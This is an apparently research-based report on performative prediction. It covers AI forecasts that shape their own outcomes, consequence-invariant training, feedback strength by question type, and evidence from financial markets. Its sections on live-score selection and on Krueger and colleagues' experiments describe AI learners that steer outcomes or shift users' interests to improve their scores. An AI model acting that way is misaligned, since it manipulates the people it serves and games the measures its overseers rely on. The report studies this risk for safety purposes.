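Real retraining also uses limited samples, and the errors carry over from one round to the next. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) split the error after each round into chance variation in the latest data and the effect of the previous round's error on the outcomes in those data. In a simple case with a slope of 0.5, the carried-over error makes the long-run standard error about 15% larger than it would be from the latest sample alone. With a slope of 0.9, the standard error is more than twice as large.

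In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used a self-training language-model system in which a router decides which responses to collect and then learns from them. Conventional confidence regions, which ignore this feedback, can miss the router's equilibrium far more often than they should. Gao and colleagues studied the uncertainty of the result and did not test whether the router learned to exploit its influence.

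Simple retraining may never settle if outcomes jump when the forecast crosses a threshold. Perdomo proved that there are calibrated forecasts that avoid this problem. To produce them, the learner publishes a forecasting rule in each round, sees an outcome and adjusts the rule to reduce its errors on a chosen list of calibration tests. After n rounds, it answers each new question with one of the n rules, picked at random. The average error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

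That suits a hospital that scores thousands of similar patients. Perdomo gives the example of a heart-attack prediction that changes a patient's habits and treatment. The approach doesn't help with a question that comes up once, such as whether a particular war will start. The proof also assumes that forecasts change only the outcomes, not the facts the forecaster sees about each case.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster that passes enough of these tests is *performatively stable*, which means that no rival from a chosen comparison group would have scored better on the outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions produced. A rival might still do much better on the outcomes that its own predictions would have produced. A newspaper that always printed 60% for the bank would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Always printing 10%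 would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.09. Perdomo shows that a fully calibrated forecaster can even get the worst score in its comparison group when each forecaster is scored on the outcomes its own predictions produce.

A forecaster can still be accurate, in the sense of being calibrated, when its forecasts affect the outcomes. But once it is calibrated on those outcomes and has used all its information, it can improve its score further only by changing them. A developer who keeps pushing for a better live score after that is pushing the forecaster to steer outcomes.

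### Picking versions by their live record

A developer's choices can favor answers that influence the outcome, even if influence plays no part in any individual training step. Suppose a company gives one version of its model to some newspapers and a second version to others. The first gives 90% for banks like the one above, the second gives 100%, and neither models depositors. The company later keeps the second version because it has the better record, which came from causing more runs.

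Chance slows this process down. The company would need about 340 such questions for each version before the difference in average score reached two standard errors. Few forecasters see hundreds of similar bank runs, but navigation services and video platforms make millions of predictions.

The company could instead publish only the 90% forecasts and score the other version's unpublished forecasts on the same banks. The unpublished version would then lose, because its average score would be 0.100, which is worse than the published version's 0.090. Influencing outcomes improves a version's score only when each version is judged on the outcomes it helped to bring about.

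Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran early experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were not there. They were concerned that a routine change to the training method could make the learner start acting on it.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a worse score now to get an easier question later.

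Systems given ordinary training passed the first test. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and, at intervals, duplicates of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth. This often led to high levels of failure, although nobody had changed the scoring. The second test used a game in which cooperating hurts the player now but helps it on its next move. The learner was supposed to care only about the current round, so it should never have cooperated, but population-based training sometimes made it do so, as did Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method.

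Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shift with what they see. Recommenders trained with population-based training shifted those interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it, and changed the user base more even when accuracy was equal.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves learners between separate copies of the environment, so if one learner makes its surroundings more predictable, another gets the benefit. It worked in the two small tests but failed in the recommender, which is the closest of the three to a real product. These were toy systems from 2020, so they establish that a selection step can reveal an incentive to steer, but not how often that happens in today's models. Oesterheld and colleagues later gave the same warning about using an automatic search to find good training settings. If the search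 judges each setting by its accumulated live score, it favours settings that produce steering.

### Predicting effects without rewarding them

Bengio and colleagues would ban all of these rewards. Under their "consequence-invariant training", the scoring, the updates and the choice between saved versions may depend only on a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what follows, or might follow, from releasing its answers. This rules out picking the saved version with the smallest errors after release. If a bank run follows a published forecast, developers may add the forecast and the run to a later model's data as ordinary evidence of how depositors behave.

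The predictor still forecasts what would follow from each possible answer, and the separate code described earlier decides which one to release. This layer looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = the predicted chance of a run if the newspaper prints q,

which is the fixed-point condition again. For the bank with three correct forecasts, it finds 10%, 60% and 90%. If its audited criteria favour the lowest predicted chance of harm, it prints 10%. If no figure satisfies the condition, the code can release the one with the smallest mismatch. In the Covid example from the first section, that would still be wrong by about 50 points.

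The same layer can withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much compared with releasing nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% without any forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90% would raise it to 90%. The odds would then rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81.

This design still chooses answers for their effects, but people write the preference down in advance, and other people can check it. Although that is an improvement, it leaves a hard decision to the designers, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly everyone would prefer the calm bank, but if a question about an election had two correct forecasts, each favouring a different candidate, no choice between them would be neutral.

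### Would the predictor be safe without the reward?

A predictor might come to favour certain outcomes that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues respond with a statistical argument about harms that require many errors in the same direction. For example, a chatbot safety filter would have to misjudge thousands of messages before it caused serious damage. Very few possible predictors would make exactly those errors, and training in which consequences play no part would not favour the ones that do.

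By their theorem, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training score, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In their example, a filter must make 10,000 particular errors, each with a 1% chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative. Errors in one neural network tend to share causes, so the real probability could be vastly larger.

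The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on C and R being small. Nobody can calculate either for a real system. Experiments could find many dangerous predictors with similar scores, which would show that R is too large, but they could not prove that R is small.

The argument also fits the bank run poorly, because the theorem is about harms that no single mistake is likely to cause, and a single printed forecast of 90% may be enough to start a run. In such cases, protection comes from the layer that checks answers before release. But that layer gets its harm estimates from the same predictor, so one bad estimate could let the forecast through.

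The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result, and that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may not be true of a storm warning. It doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that influence one another. The design also requires training the predictor from scratch on data labelled to distinguish "the analyst said the bank is safe" from "the bank is safe". The guarantees therefore don't apply to existing chatbots, although Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with retrained language models could provide some evidence about the approach.

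The paper raises and answers several objections. One is that a predictor trained to minimise error might learn to influence the world so that its errors shrink. The paper answers that errors on future events never reach the current training run, so training doesn't reward influencing those events. This answer works for the training signal, provided the developers keep live results out of every decision about the model, including informal ones.

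Another objection is that a model's answers may not reflect everything it has worked out internally. Requiring the predictor to reason in explicit statements, and to give each one a probability that the system can check against the others, should expose some of this hidden reasoning. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may represent things that never appear in its statements.

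The rule developers would follow also differs from the property they want. The paper defines that property through symmetry. If two possible futures look exactly alike given the system's starting assumptions and everything that has happened so far, swapping their labels should not change how the predictor treats them.

In one example, a marker moves left or right at random, and a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. Any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true once it is made, so a predictor scored on accuracy can steer the marker by choosing among them. A predictor with the symmetry property cannot pull the marker towards a chosen spot on the right from both directions, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the matching spot on the left. It could still pull the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image. A bank run and a quiet week are not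 mirror images of each other, so it is unclear how much protection the property gives in such cases. Bengio and colleagues say the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the ban on rewards for later work.

The ban applies to the company that trains the predictor, but the company can't stop its customers from choosing by results. If newspapers and banks subscribe to whichever service has the best live record, and some services improve their records by influencing outcomes, customers will favor those services even though developers have stopped selecting predictors this way. Public leaderboards that score live questions could have the same effect if readers acted on the competitors' forecasts. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the forecasts can change outcomes, which varies greatly between types of question.

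## How can questions be ranked by the strength of the feedback?

The slope of the response function measures the strength of the feedback, but for most questions nobody has measured it. Multiplying three factors gives a rough estimate:

- Reach is the share of the people who decide the outcome who see the answer.
- Response is how far those people change course per unit change in the forecast.
- Leverage is how far the chance of the outcome moves per unit change in course.

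This breakdown and the ranking of question types below are this report's own synthesis. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Someone asks a chatbot whether they will finish an evening course. Only the user decides whether to keep attending, and the user sees the answer, so reach is 1. Suppose a forecast of 100% instead of 0% makes the user 30 percentage points more likely to keep attending, and attending raises the chance of finishing by 90 points. The slope is then 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

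Suppose 20% of voters in a close election see a forecast of a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose also that raising the forecast from 0% to 100% persuades 2% of those voters to back the candidate, and that each extra percentage point of vote share adds 10 percentage points to the candidate's chance of winning. The slope is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.04.

Raising the forecast by 50 points would therefore add 13.5 points to the student's chance and 2 points to the candidate's.

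The slope is zero if any factor is zero. Millions of people see an eclipse forecast, and many respond by buying dark glasses, but their leverage over the eclipse is zero. Boeken and colleagues call such an outcome forecast-invariant.

### Checking the election example against real figures

A leverage of 10 is modest for a close race. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Gelman calculated that a 0.4-point change in vote share corresponded to a change of about 10 points in win probability (*A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing*, 2024). That is a leverage of 25, which would raise the slope in the example to 0.10. Leverage falls quickly as a race becomes lopsided. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, Gelman's figure implies a leverage of only about 1 for a candidate expected to finish four points above the share needed to win.

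A reach of 20% looks high for chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October 2026 Pew survey of 5,273 US adults, which found that about half of US adults use chatbots but only 8% were using them for information about that year's elections. With a reach of 8% and a leverage of 25, the slope is 0.04 again. Even 8% overstates the reach of a single forecast, because these people use different chatbots and mostly want information about candidates and issues. A forecast on a newspaper's front page could reach far more voters.

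Response is the hardest factor to estimate, and it differs between groups. When several groups affect an outcome, their slopes add up. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses a similar sum for prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast. The paper weights the responses of elites, media, voters and traders by each group's influence on the outcome. Nechepurenko argues that elites respond far more than voters.

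For example, suppose 80% of a party's large donors see the forecast, raising the forecast from 0% to 100% attracts 30% of those donors' money, and attracting all the large donors' money would raise the candidate's chance of winning by 20 points. Donors then add 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048 to the slope, slightly more than the whole electorate adds in the invented example.

Nechepurenko expects people to respond most when a forecast is public, easy to understand and credible, when it doesn't quickly reverse, and when they are trying to coordinate under uncertainty. Nechepurenko acknowledges that studies of public forecasts have found mixed effects.

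Multiplying the factors works less well when people react to one another. A bank may survive if one depositor in ten withdraws and fail if three in ten do, so leverage is small at first and then suddenly large.

### Performative power

Researchers have used a similar multiplication to study large technology companies. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. For each possible change f, they compare a person's current data, z(u), with the data that person would have after the change, z_f(u). Performative power is then

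P = the largest value, over all f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Because P is a maximum, an experiment with any one change gives a lower bound on P, and the experimenter doesn't need a model of the whole market. Hardt and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the accuracy a firm can gain by steering people is at most a constant times P, so a firm with no performative power can improve its predictions only by learning more about the world as it is.

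Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the idea to estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google and that 70% of those visits happen while the site is one of the top two results. In experiments, consistently moving the top result down could cut its traffic by up to 66%, and they assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. The first two numbers correspond to reach and the last two to response. There is no separate leverage term because the outcome is the traffic itself.

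That difference matters for elections. In the invented example, moving the forecast from 0% to 100% shifts only 0.4% of the vote, so performative power measured in votes would look tiny. But with Gelman's leverage, the same shift changes the win probability by 10 points. Performative power also describes the most a firm could do, whereas the slope describes how an outcome responds to the forecast people actually see.

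### When many people get the same answer

A question can look private when thousands of other people are asking it too. Suppose a school-leaver asks a chatbot whether there will be a shortage of nurses in ten years. One person's career choice won't noticeably change the answer. But suppose 40% of school-leavers ask the same chatbot, moving its forecast from 0% to 100% leads 2% of them to train as nurses, and each additional 1% of all school-leavers who train cuts the chance of a shortage by 10 points. The slope is then 0.4 × 0.02 × (−10) = −0.08, which is twice the size of the election example's slope. (These numbers are invented too.)

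Competition can reduce this effect. Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecast has more influence than one of several competing forecasts. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions, and it falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

If four equally popular chatbots answered the school-leavers independently, each would reach 10% of them and have a slope of only −0.02. But if all four gave the same answer because they had learned from similar text, their combined slope would still be −0.08. Measuring each company's power separately would miss this combined effect.

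### Direction and time

The sign of the slope depends on what people do with the forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. The districts want these forecasts to be self-defeating. If a student saw the same forecast, got discouraged and stopped studying, it would be self-fulfilling.

The direction of the feedback can also depend on the exact question. Suppose a trusted forecaster predicts that a share now worth $100 will be worth $110 in June. Buyers may push the price to $110 today, which helps the June forecast come true. If they do, anyone who buys tomorrow expecting a 10% gain by June will have missed it.

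More time before the outcome usually gives more people a chance to see a forecast and act on it. It also gives other events more time to outweigh the forecast, so a longer wait doesn't always mean a steeper slope. A forecast can affect the result only while someone can still change it. Once the polls have closed, a forecast of an election's winner has a slope of zero, even if nobody has counted the votes yet.

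### Why surprise matters

People have little reason to change course if a forecast matches what they already expected. Let q be the chance of the outcome if nobody reads the forecast, r the chance that readers already expected, and b the slope. If the response is a straight line, then

f(p) = q + b(p − r).

The term p − r is the surprise. Setting f(p) equal to p gives the fixed point:

p = (q − br)/(1 − b).

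Suppose the student on the evening course has a 50% chance of finishing but expects only 30%. With a slope of 0.27, a forecast of 50% encourages the student and raises the chance to 55.4%. The forecast that stays correct once the student hears it is 57.4%. With the same starting percentages, the correct forecast is 50.8% for the election, where the slope is 0.04, and 43.3% for a slope of −0.5, as in the epidemic example.

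If readers already expected q, the correct forecast is q, however steep the slope. The bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p had a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper printed nothing. In the new formula, r was therefore zero, so depositors had not expected a run at all. If they had already expected a 20% chance, printing 20% would have changed nothing, and the correct forecast would have been 20% instead of 40%.

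An AI adviser has more influence when its forecast differs from what people already believe and they have reason to trust it. A forecast that repeats a well-known poll average or market price should therefore have little effect. Bad forecasters often surprise people too, but their readers have less reason to respond.

Real readers start with different expectations. A forecast of 50% may encourage someone who expected 30% and discourage someone who expected 70%. If responses are linear and the two groups are the same size, the effects cancel out. The formula covers only reactions to the forecast number, but in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, people changed their choices after learning that an AI had made a prediction about them, even though they had not seen the prediction.

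### Does the feedback change the best answer?

Some feedback is too weak to change which answer is best. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a test for systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, including a blank. It calls a question "top answer preserving" if the same answer would earn the highest expected reward whether the system stays silent or people see its answer.

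Suppose a publisher asks which of two novels will sell more copies. If the system gave no answer, novel A would sell 50,000 and novel B 40,000. If the publisher's advertising adds 5,000 sales to whichever novel the system names, naming B raises its sales to only 45,000, so A is still the right answer. If the advertising adds 20,000, whichever novel the system names will sell more. The question then fails the test, because the system's answer determines the winner. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions worst when the system can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

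However, a question can have this flaw and still pass. Suppose a newspaper asks for a yes-or-no answer about the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and depositors treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%. If the system stays silent, "no" is right 80% of the time. If the newspaper publishes the answer, "no" is still right 80% of the time, and "yes" is right 70% of the time. The question passes because "no" is the best answer in both cases. But a mistaken "yes" would raise the chance of a run from 20% to 70% and would then probably look correct.

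The test shows whether feedback would change the choice of a system that always finds the best-scoring answer. It offers less protection when the system makes mistakes. It also doesn't carry over well to probabilities, because even a gentle slope can change which figure is correct.

### Seven types of question

The table ranks seven types of question from the weakest usual feedback (1) to the strongest (7). The ranks are provisional and assume that many people see the election and market forecasts, that leaders or their staff sometimes see forecasts about their decisions, and that users ask about their own plans directly. The last column shows whether the wording invites a model to represent its own influence.

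| Rank | Type | Example | How the answer affects the outcome | Usual direction | Does the wording invite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settled facts and natural events | When is the next solar eclipse? | It doesn't | None | No |
| 2 | Diffuse social trends | Will there be a shortage of nurses in ten years? | Many people make slightly different choices | Varies; shortage warnings tend to be self-defeating | Rarely |
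| 3 | Elections | Will the governor win again? | Voters, donors and campaigns react | Either | Rarely |
| 4 | Market prices | Will this share be above $110 in June? | Traders buy or sell | Often self-fulfilling for the price level | Rarely |
| 5 | Acts of a few leaders | Will the board cancel the launch? | A decision-maker or an aide reads it | Either; warnings may be self-defeating | Sometimes, if it mentions that they will read the answer |
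| 6 | The user's own choices | Will I finish this course? | The user reads it and decides | Often self-fulfilling; warnings can be self-defeating | Often |
| 7 | The AI's own answers, or people's reactions to them | How many drivers will follow your advice? | The answer is part of what the question is about | Either; there may be no correct answer | Yes |

Questions about market prices rank above questions about elections because traders can profit by acting quickly on a forecast, while most voters have already made up their minds. A few leaders can have more influence on an outcome than millions of voters, but they may never see the forecast, and they often have better information. People who ask about their own plans always see the answer, so their questions rank higher.

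The seventh type includes the most extreme cases. If someone asks a chatbot, "Will you answer yes to this question?", either "yes" or "no" would be correct. If the question is "Will you answer no?", neither would be. Other questions of this type have much gentler slopes. If one person asks how the public will react to AI forecasts over the next decade, the answer may have almost no effect on that reaction.

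The last column doesn't always match the rank. Election and market questions rarely mention readers, although a published answer may reach many of them. A model that considers its influence only when the wording suggests it could therefore fail to do so for some of the forecasts that reach the most people.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the closest earlier typology in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. They rate uses of predictive models as low, medium or high for how strongly the predictions change the data and for how much those changes matter. Earthquake aftershocks are low on both scales, and credit scoring is high on both. Bail predictions are rated medium for strength, because a judge makes the final decision, but high for impact, because people can lose their liberty.

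The second scale is useful because strong feedback isn't always important. A forecast may have a large effect on whether someone goes jogging and only a small effect on whether a war starts, but the war matters far more.

Fybish and Susnjak focus mainly on models that companies keep retraining, so their ratings for one-off forecasts differ from those that suit an AI adviser. They rate the feedback as weak when a model exploits a market once and permanently changes it, because the model is not used again. For an AI adviser, a single answer that affected its own outcome that much would count as strong feedback.

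### When the topic misleads

The slope for "Will this patient die within a month?" depends on who asks and why. It is zero if a researcher asks about old records, but it may be steep if the patient's doctors ask while deciding whether to continue life-saving treatment. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to switch to supportive care, after which the patient dies. A ranking by topic might miss this difference and put the question near the eclipse, because it sounds like a question about biology.

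Suppose that raising the forecast of death from 0% to 100% makes the doctors 40 percentage points more likely to stop treatment, and that stopping it raises the chance of death by 50 percentage points. The slope is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the patient then dies, the forecast appears correct in the records.

A hospital may also predict whether a patient will return soon after going home. If a forecast of high risk leads staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, the forecast is self-defeating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses a simplified version of such decisions. In its model, predictions are self-fulfilling if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome, and never self-fulfilling if the treatment always lowers it.

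The strength of the feedback depends on the exact outcome being forecast as well as the audience. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a hurricane forecast can save many lives without changing the storm's path. A question about the path therefore has a slope of zero. But if someone asks how many people the hurricane will kill, a high forecast may reduce the number of deaths by persuading more people to leave.

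A ranking by topic can also overstate the feedback. Elections rank fairly high, but when a student privately asks who will win a foreign election, the answer will have almost no effect on the result. The effect could be much larger if a party's largest donor asked the same question in the same words. A system that ranks questions by their wording alone would treat the two requests alike.

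## Do forecasts move markets?

If traders believe a forecast, their trades can move a price within minutes, which uses up the profit the forecast seemed to offer. Suppose a 50-cent contract on a prediction market pays $1 if it rains in London on Saturday, and an AI forecaster publishes a 60% chance of rain. Traders who trust the forecast expect to gain 10 cents per contract, so they buy. This raises the price, and once it reaches 60 cents, no expected profit is left.

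As with the $110 share in the previous section, the forecast helps cause the higher price but leaves no profit for anyone who buys tomorrow. If the question is whether it will rain, the slope is zero, because buying contracts doesn't change the weather.

### Thin and deep markets

A market is deep if large orders barely move the price, and thin if small ones move it a lot. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a simple rule for this in a simulated market:

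new price = old price + δ × (buy orders − sell orders) / number of traders.

A deep market has a small δ. Suppose 100 traders together order 30 more shares than they offer for sale. The price rises by 30 cents if δ is 1, and by $6 if δ is 20.

A forecast's effect on the price also depends on how many people see it. A trader with a private forecast and little money can keep profiting in a deep market, because the trades hardly affect the price. When a forecast of rising prices is public, many people try to buy at once, and the price may jump before most of them can trade. Over longer periods, other investors can sell if they think the price has risen too far.

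### Stock tips on television

Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams measured these effects in *Market Madness?* (2009) using *Mad Money*, an American television show whose host, Jim Cramer, recommended shares in the evening, after the stock exchange had closed. They calculated the change from each share's closing price to its opening price the next morning, then subtracted the average change for similar companies. This adjusted rise averaged 3.38% after 331 first-time "buy" recommendations in 2005 and 2006. It averaged 6.69% for companies in the smallest of five size groups and 0.67% for those in the largest.

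The broadcast probably caused most of this. The crew usually taped the show earlier in the day, but prices reacted only in the hour when it aired. The jump was also larger when more wealthy households were watching, while the number of low-income viewers made no difference. Reach, in the previous section's sense, depends on how many viewers have money to invest.

Much of the effect was temporary. When Cramer's tip was the only news about a company, its share price rose 3.8% overnight, but a gain of only 1.1% remained after 50 days. The researchers found little evidence that Cramer was good at picking shares. The published version of *Market Madness?* adds that "sell" recommendations had weak effects, perhaps because any viewer can buy a share but few already own it.

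Old information can move a price when more people notice it. Engelberg and colleagues describe how the share price of EntreMed, a cancer drug company, tripled in May 1998 after a favourable front-page article in the New York Times. The journal Nature had published the same information five months earlier. An AI forecast that contains nothing new could similarly move a price if it reaches investors who missed the original information.

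### How long a push lasts

Other traders don't always correct a price that somebody has moved for no reason. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. For each market, the researchers chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days.

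The bets carried no information, but other traders couldn't know that, and some may have taken the new price as evidence. The effect faded faster in markets with more traders and in markets where another forecasting site had published a probability.

These markets were very thin. An average of 27 people had traded in each, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. They contrast their result with an older experiment by Camerer, who placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

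### A formula that changed the prices it predicted

A forecast can shape prices for years if traders build it into their work. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. The Black–Scholes formula calculates what an option should cost. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formula succeeded because it changed the market, not because it discovered a pattern that already existed in prices. Traders on the Chicago Board Options Exchange used it to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved prices closer to those it calculated. The market also changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more realistic.

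Brisset notes that the success MacKenzie and Millo describe lasted from 1973 to 1987. The US stock market crashed in October of that year. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), investors then had $60–90 billion of shares in "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. These formulas drew on option theory, which assumed that prices move smoothly, but the selling helped make prices fall abruptly. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, is named for cases like this, where using a model undermines its assumptions.

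### When ChatGPT stops working

Researchers can rarely see what chatbots tell investors, but they can compare trading during a chatbot outage with trading at other times. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news.

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. For each share, the study compared trading during the outage with trading at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%, and prices became about 9% less volatile. When the test used the day before each outage instead, trading did not change significantly.

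Both studies found that prices moved less during outages, but they explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues think fewer people were trading on good information, and find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He thinks ChatGPT normally leads investors to trade alike and overreact. Share prices moved together less during outages, when the strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times. When ChatGPT was working, price moves that followed heavy selling by individuals tended to reverse within days.

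The evidence for herding is mixed. If ChatGPT pushed investors towards the same side of a trade, their buying and selling should have been more evenly balanced during outages, but the size of the imbalance didn't change significantly. Several estimates for reversals are only marginally significant. Neither study isolates the effect of forecasts, because many users may have been asking ChatGPT to summarise news.

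*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses records of real questions and answers from an AI platform. Share returns were higher on days when the answers were more positive, but this doesn't mean the answers moved prices. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the AI mostly repeats existing market sentiment and has no independent influence on trading.

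Outage studies also miss AI's influence through software that is already running. *AIDA* (2026) combines a registry of 5,868 AI outages with trading records from cryptocurrency networks. It found that outages delayed new trading programs but did not stop existing ones.

### AI forecasters as traders

If many traders use similar forecasts, their competition should shrink the profits. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for the share prices of 4,123 US companies. GPT-4 predicted the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, though nobody could have traded in time to profit from that reaction. Prices then drifted further in the same direction for a day or two. Buying after good news and selling after bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

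The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that wider use of AI made prices more efficient. But most of the largest drop came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so competition from its users can't explain that part.

By 2026, several companies were selling AI forecasts to traders. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one founder who claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* names the first company as Preseen and puts the winnings at $1.9 million. Both founders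 benefit from such claims because they sell forecasts, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to discuss their results.

Even if the profits are real, they are evidence of accurate forecasts, not of influence over events. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting probably already has a small impact on financial markets, because some customers use it when they trade.

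More trading should make prediction markets deeper, but some more than others. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, reports that sports accounted for most of the growth in trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large platforms. Kalshi also recruits hedge funds and other trading firms as market makers, which offer to buy and sell throughout the day, according to Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*. A contract on an obscure court case may still have so little trading that one AI forecast could move its price.

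### Many traders, similar models

Financial supervisors, including the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, have warned that investors who rely on similar AI models may all buy or sell at once. In a March 2026 survey that Kohli cites, 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Direct evidence of this danger is scarce, so most of the numbers come from simulations.

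Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and found that the remaining parts were correlated across models. The correlation was stronger between more capable models. However, seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so this pattern is less certain than the paper's statistical tests suggest.

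The researchers then put AI traders into a simulated market. When the information was sound, the price stayed closer to the true value the more AI traders there were. The researchers also gave every AI trader commentary that falsely claimed the share was worth 25–30% less than its stated value. With this commentary, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI.

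Kohli calculates how many independent investors would produce the same variation in overall demand as millions of people advised by AI:

N = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

Here h is the share of the variation in advice that comes from clients' personal circumstances, and ρ is the share of the rest that is common to all AI providers. H is market concentration, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, N is about 2.0. Even with very many equally popular providers, N would be only 3.5.

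In Kohli's simulation, these shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Sharp falls across the whole market came from automated rules that sell when prices drop or become volatile. Varying those rules, spreading trades over several days and limiting AI agents' share of trading together reduced the severe falls they caused by 63%. Spreading clients across more AI providers made almost no difference. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how AI advisers trade, but they suggest that a forecast of one share's price can influence its own outcome quite differently from a forecast of a market crash.

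### When bettors can change the event

*Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Koppl and Hanke, 2026) contrasts bets on whether a hurricane will hit Hawaii, which no trader can affect, with bets on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The officials who set the rate could, in principle, bet on it, though Koppl and Hanke give no example of an official doing so on a prediction market.

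Knowing about an event is different from changing it. An official who bets on a decision that colleagues have already made may bring the price closer to the truth without changing the decision, but one who changes a vote to win a bet changes the event.

A confident forecast can make it more tempting to bet against an outcome you control. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 90% chance that a chief executive will mention a merger in a speech, and traders push the price of "yes" to 90 cents. A "no" contract then costs about 10 cents, so the executive could buy some, avoid the subject and make about 90 cents on each. The executive would make more per contract if a more certain forecast pushed the price of "no" lower, but in a thin market could buy only a few before the price rose.

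Bettors may also try to change the report that settles a bet. In March 2026 the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), people had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract that depended on whether a missile had got through. Some of them threatened Fabian to make him change the story. A forecast of whether the missile had hit the ground could not affect the answer, because the missile had already landed, but a forecast of how the contract would pay out still could.

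A falling share price can affect the company itself. It makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive, and it can alarm lenders and customers. For a bank, that alarm could contribute to a run.

### Which market questions have strong feedback?

The ratings below assume that investors can see the forecast and have reason to trust it.

| Question | Feedback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
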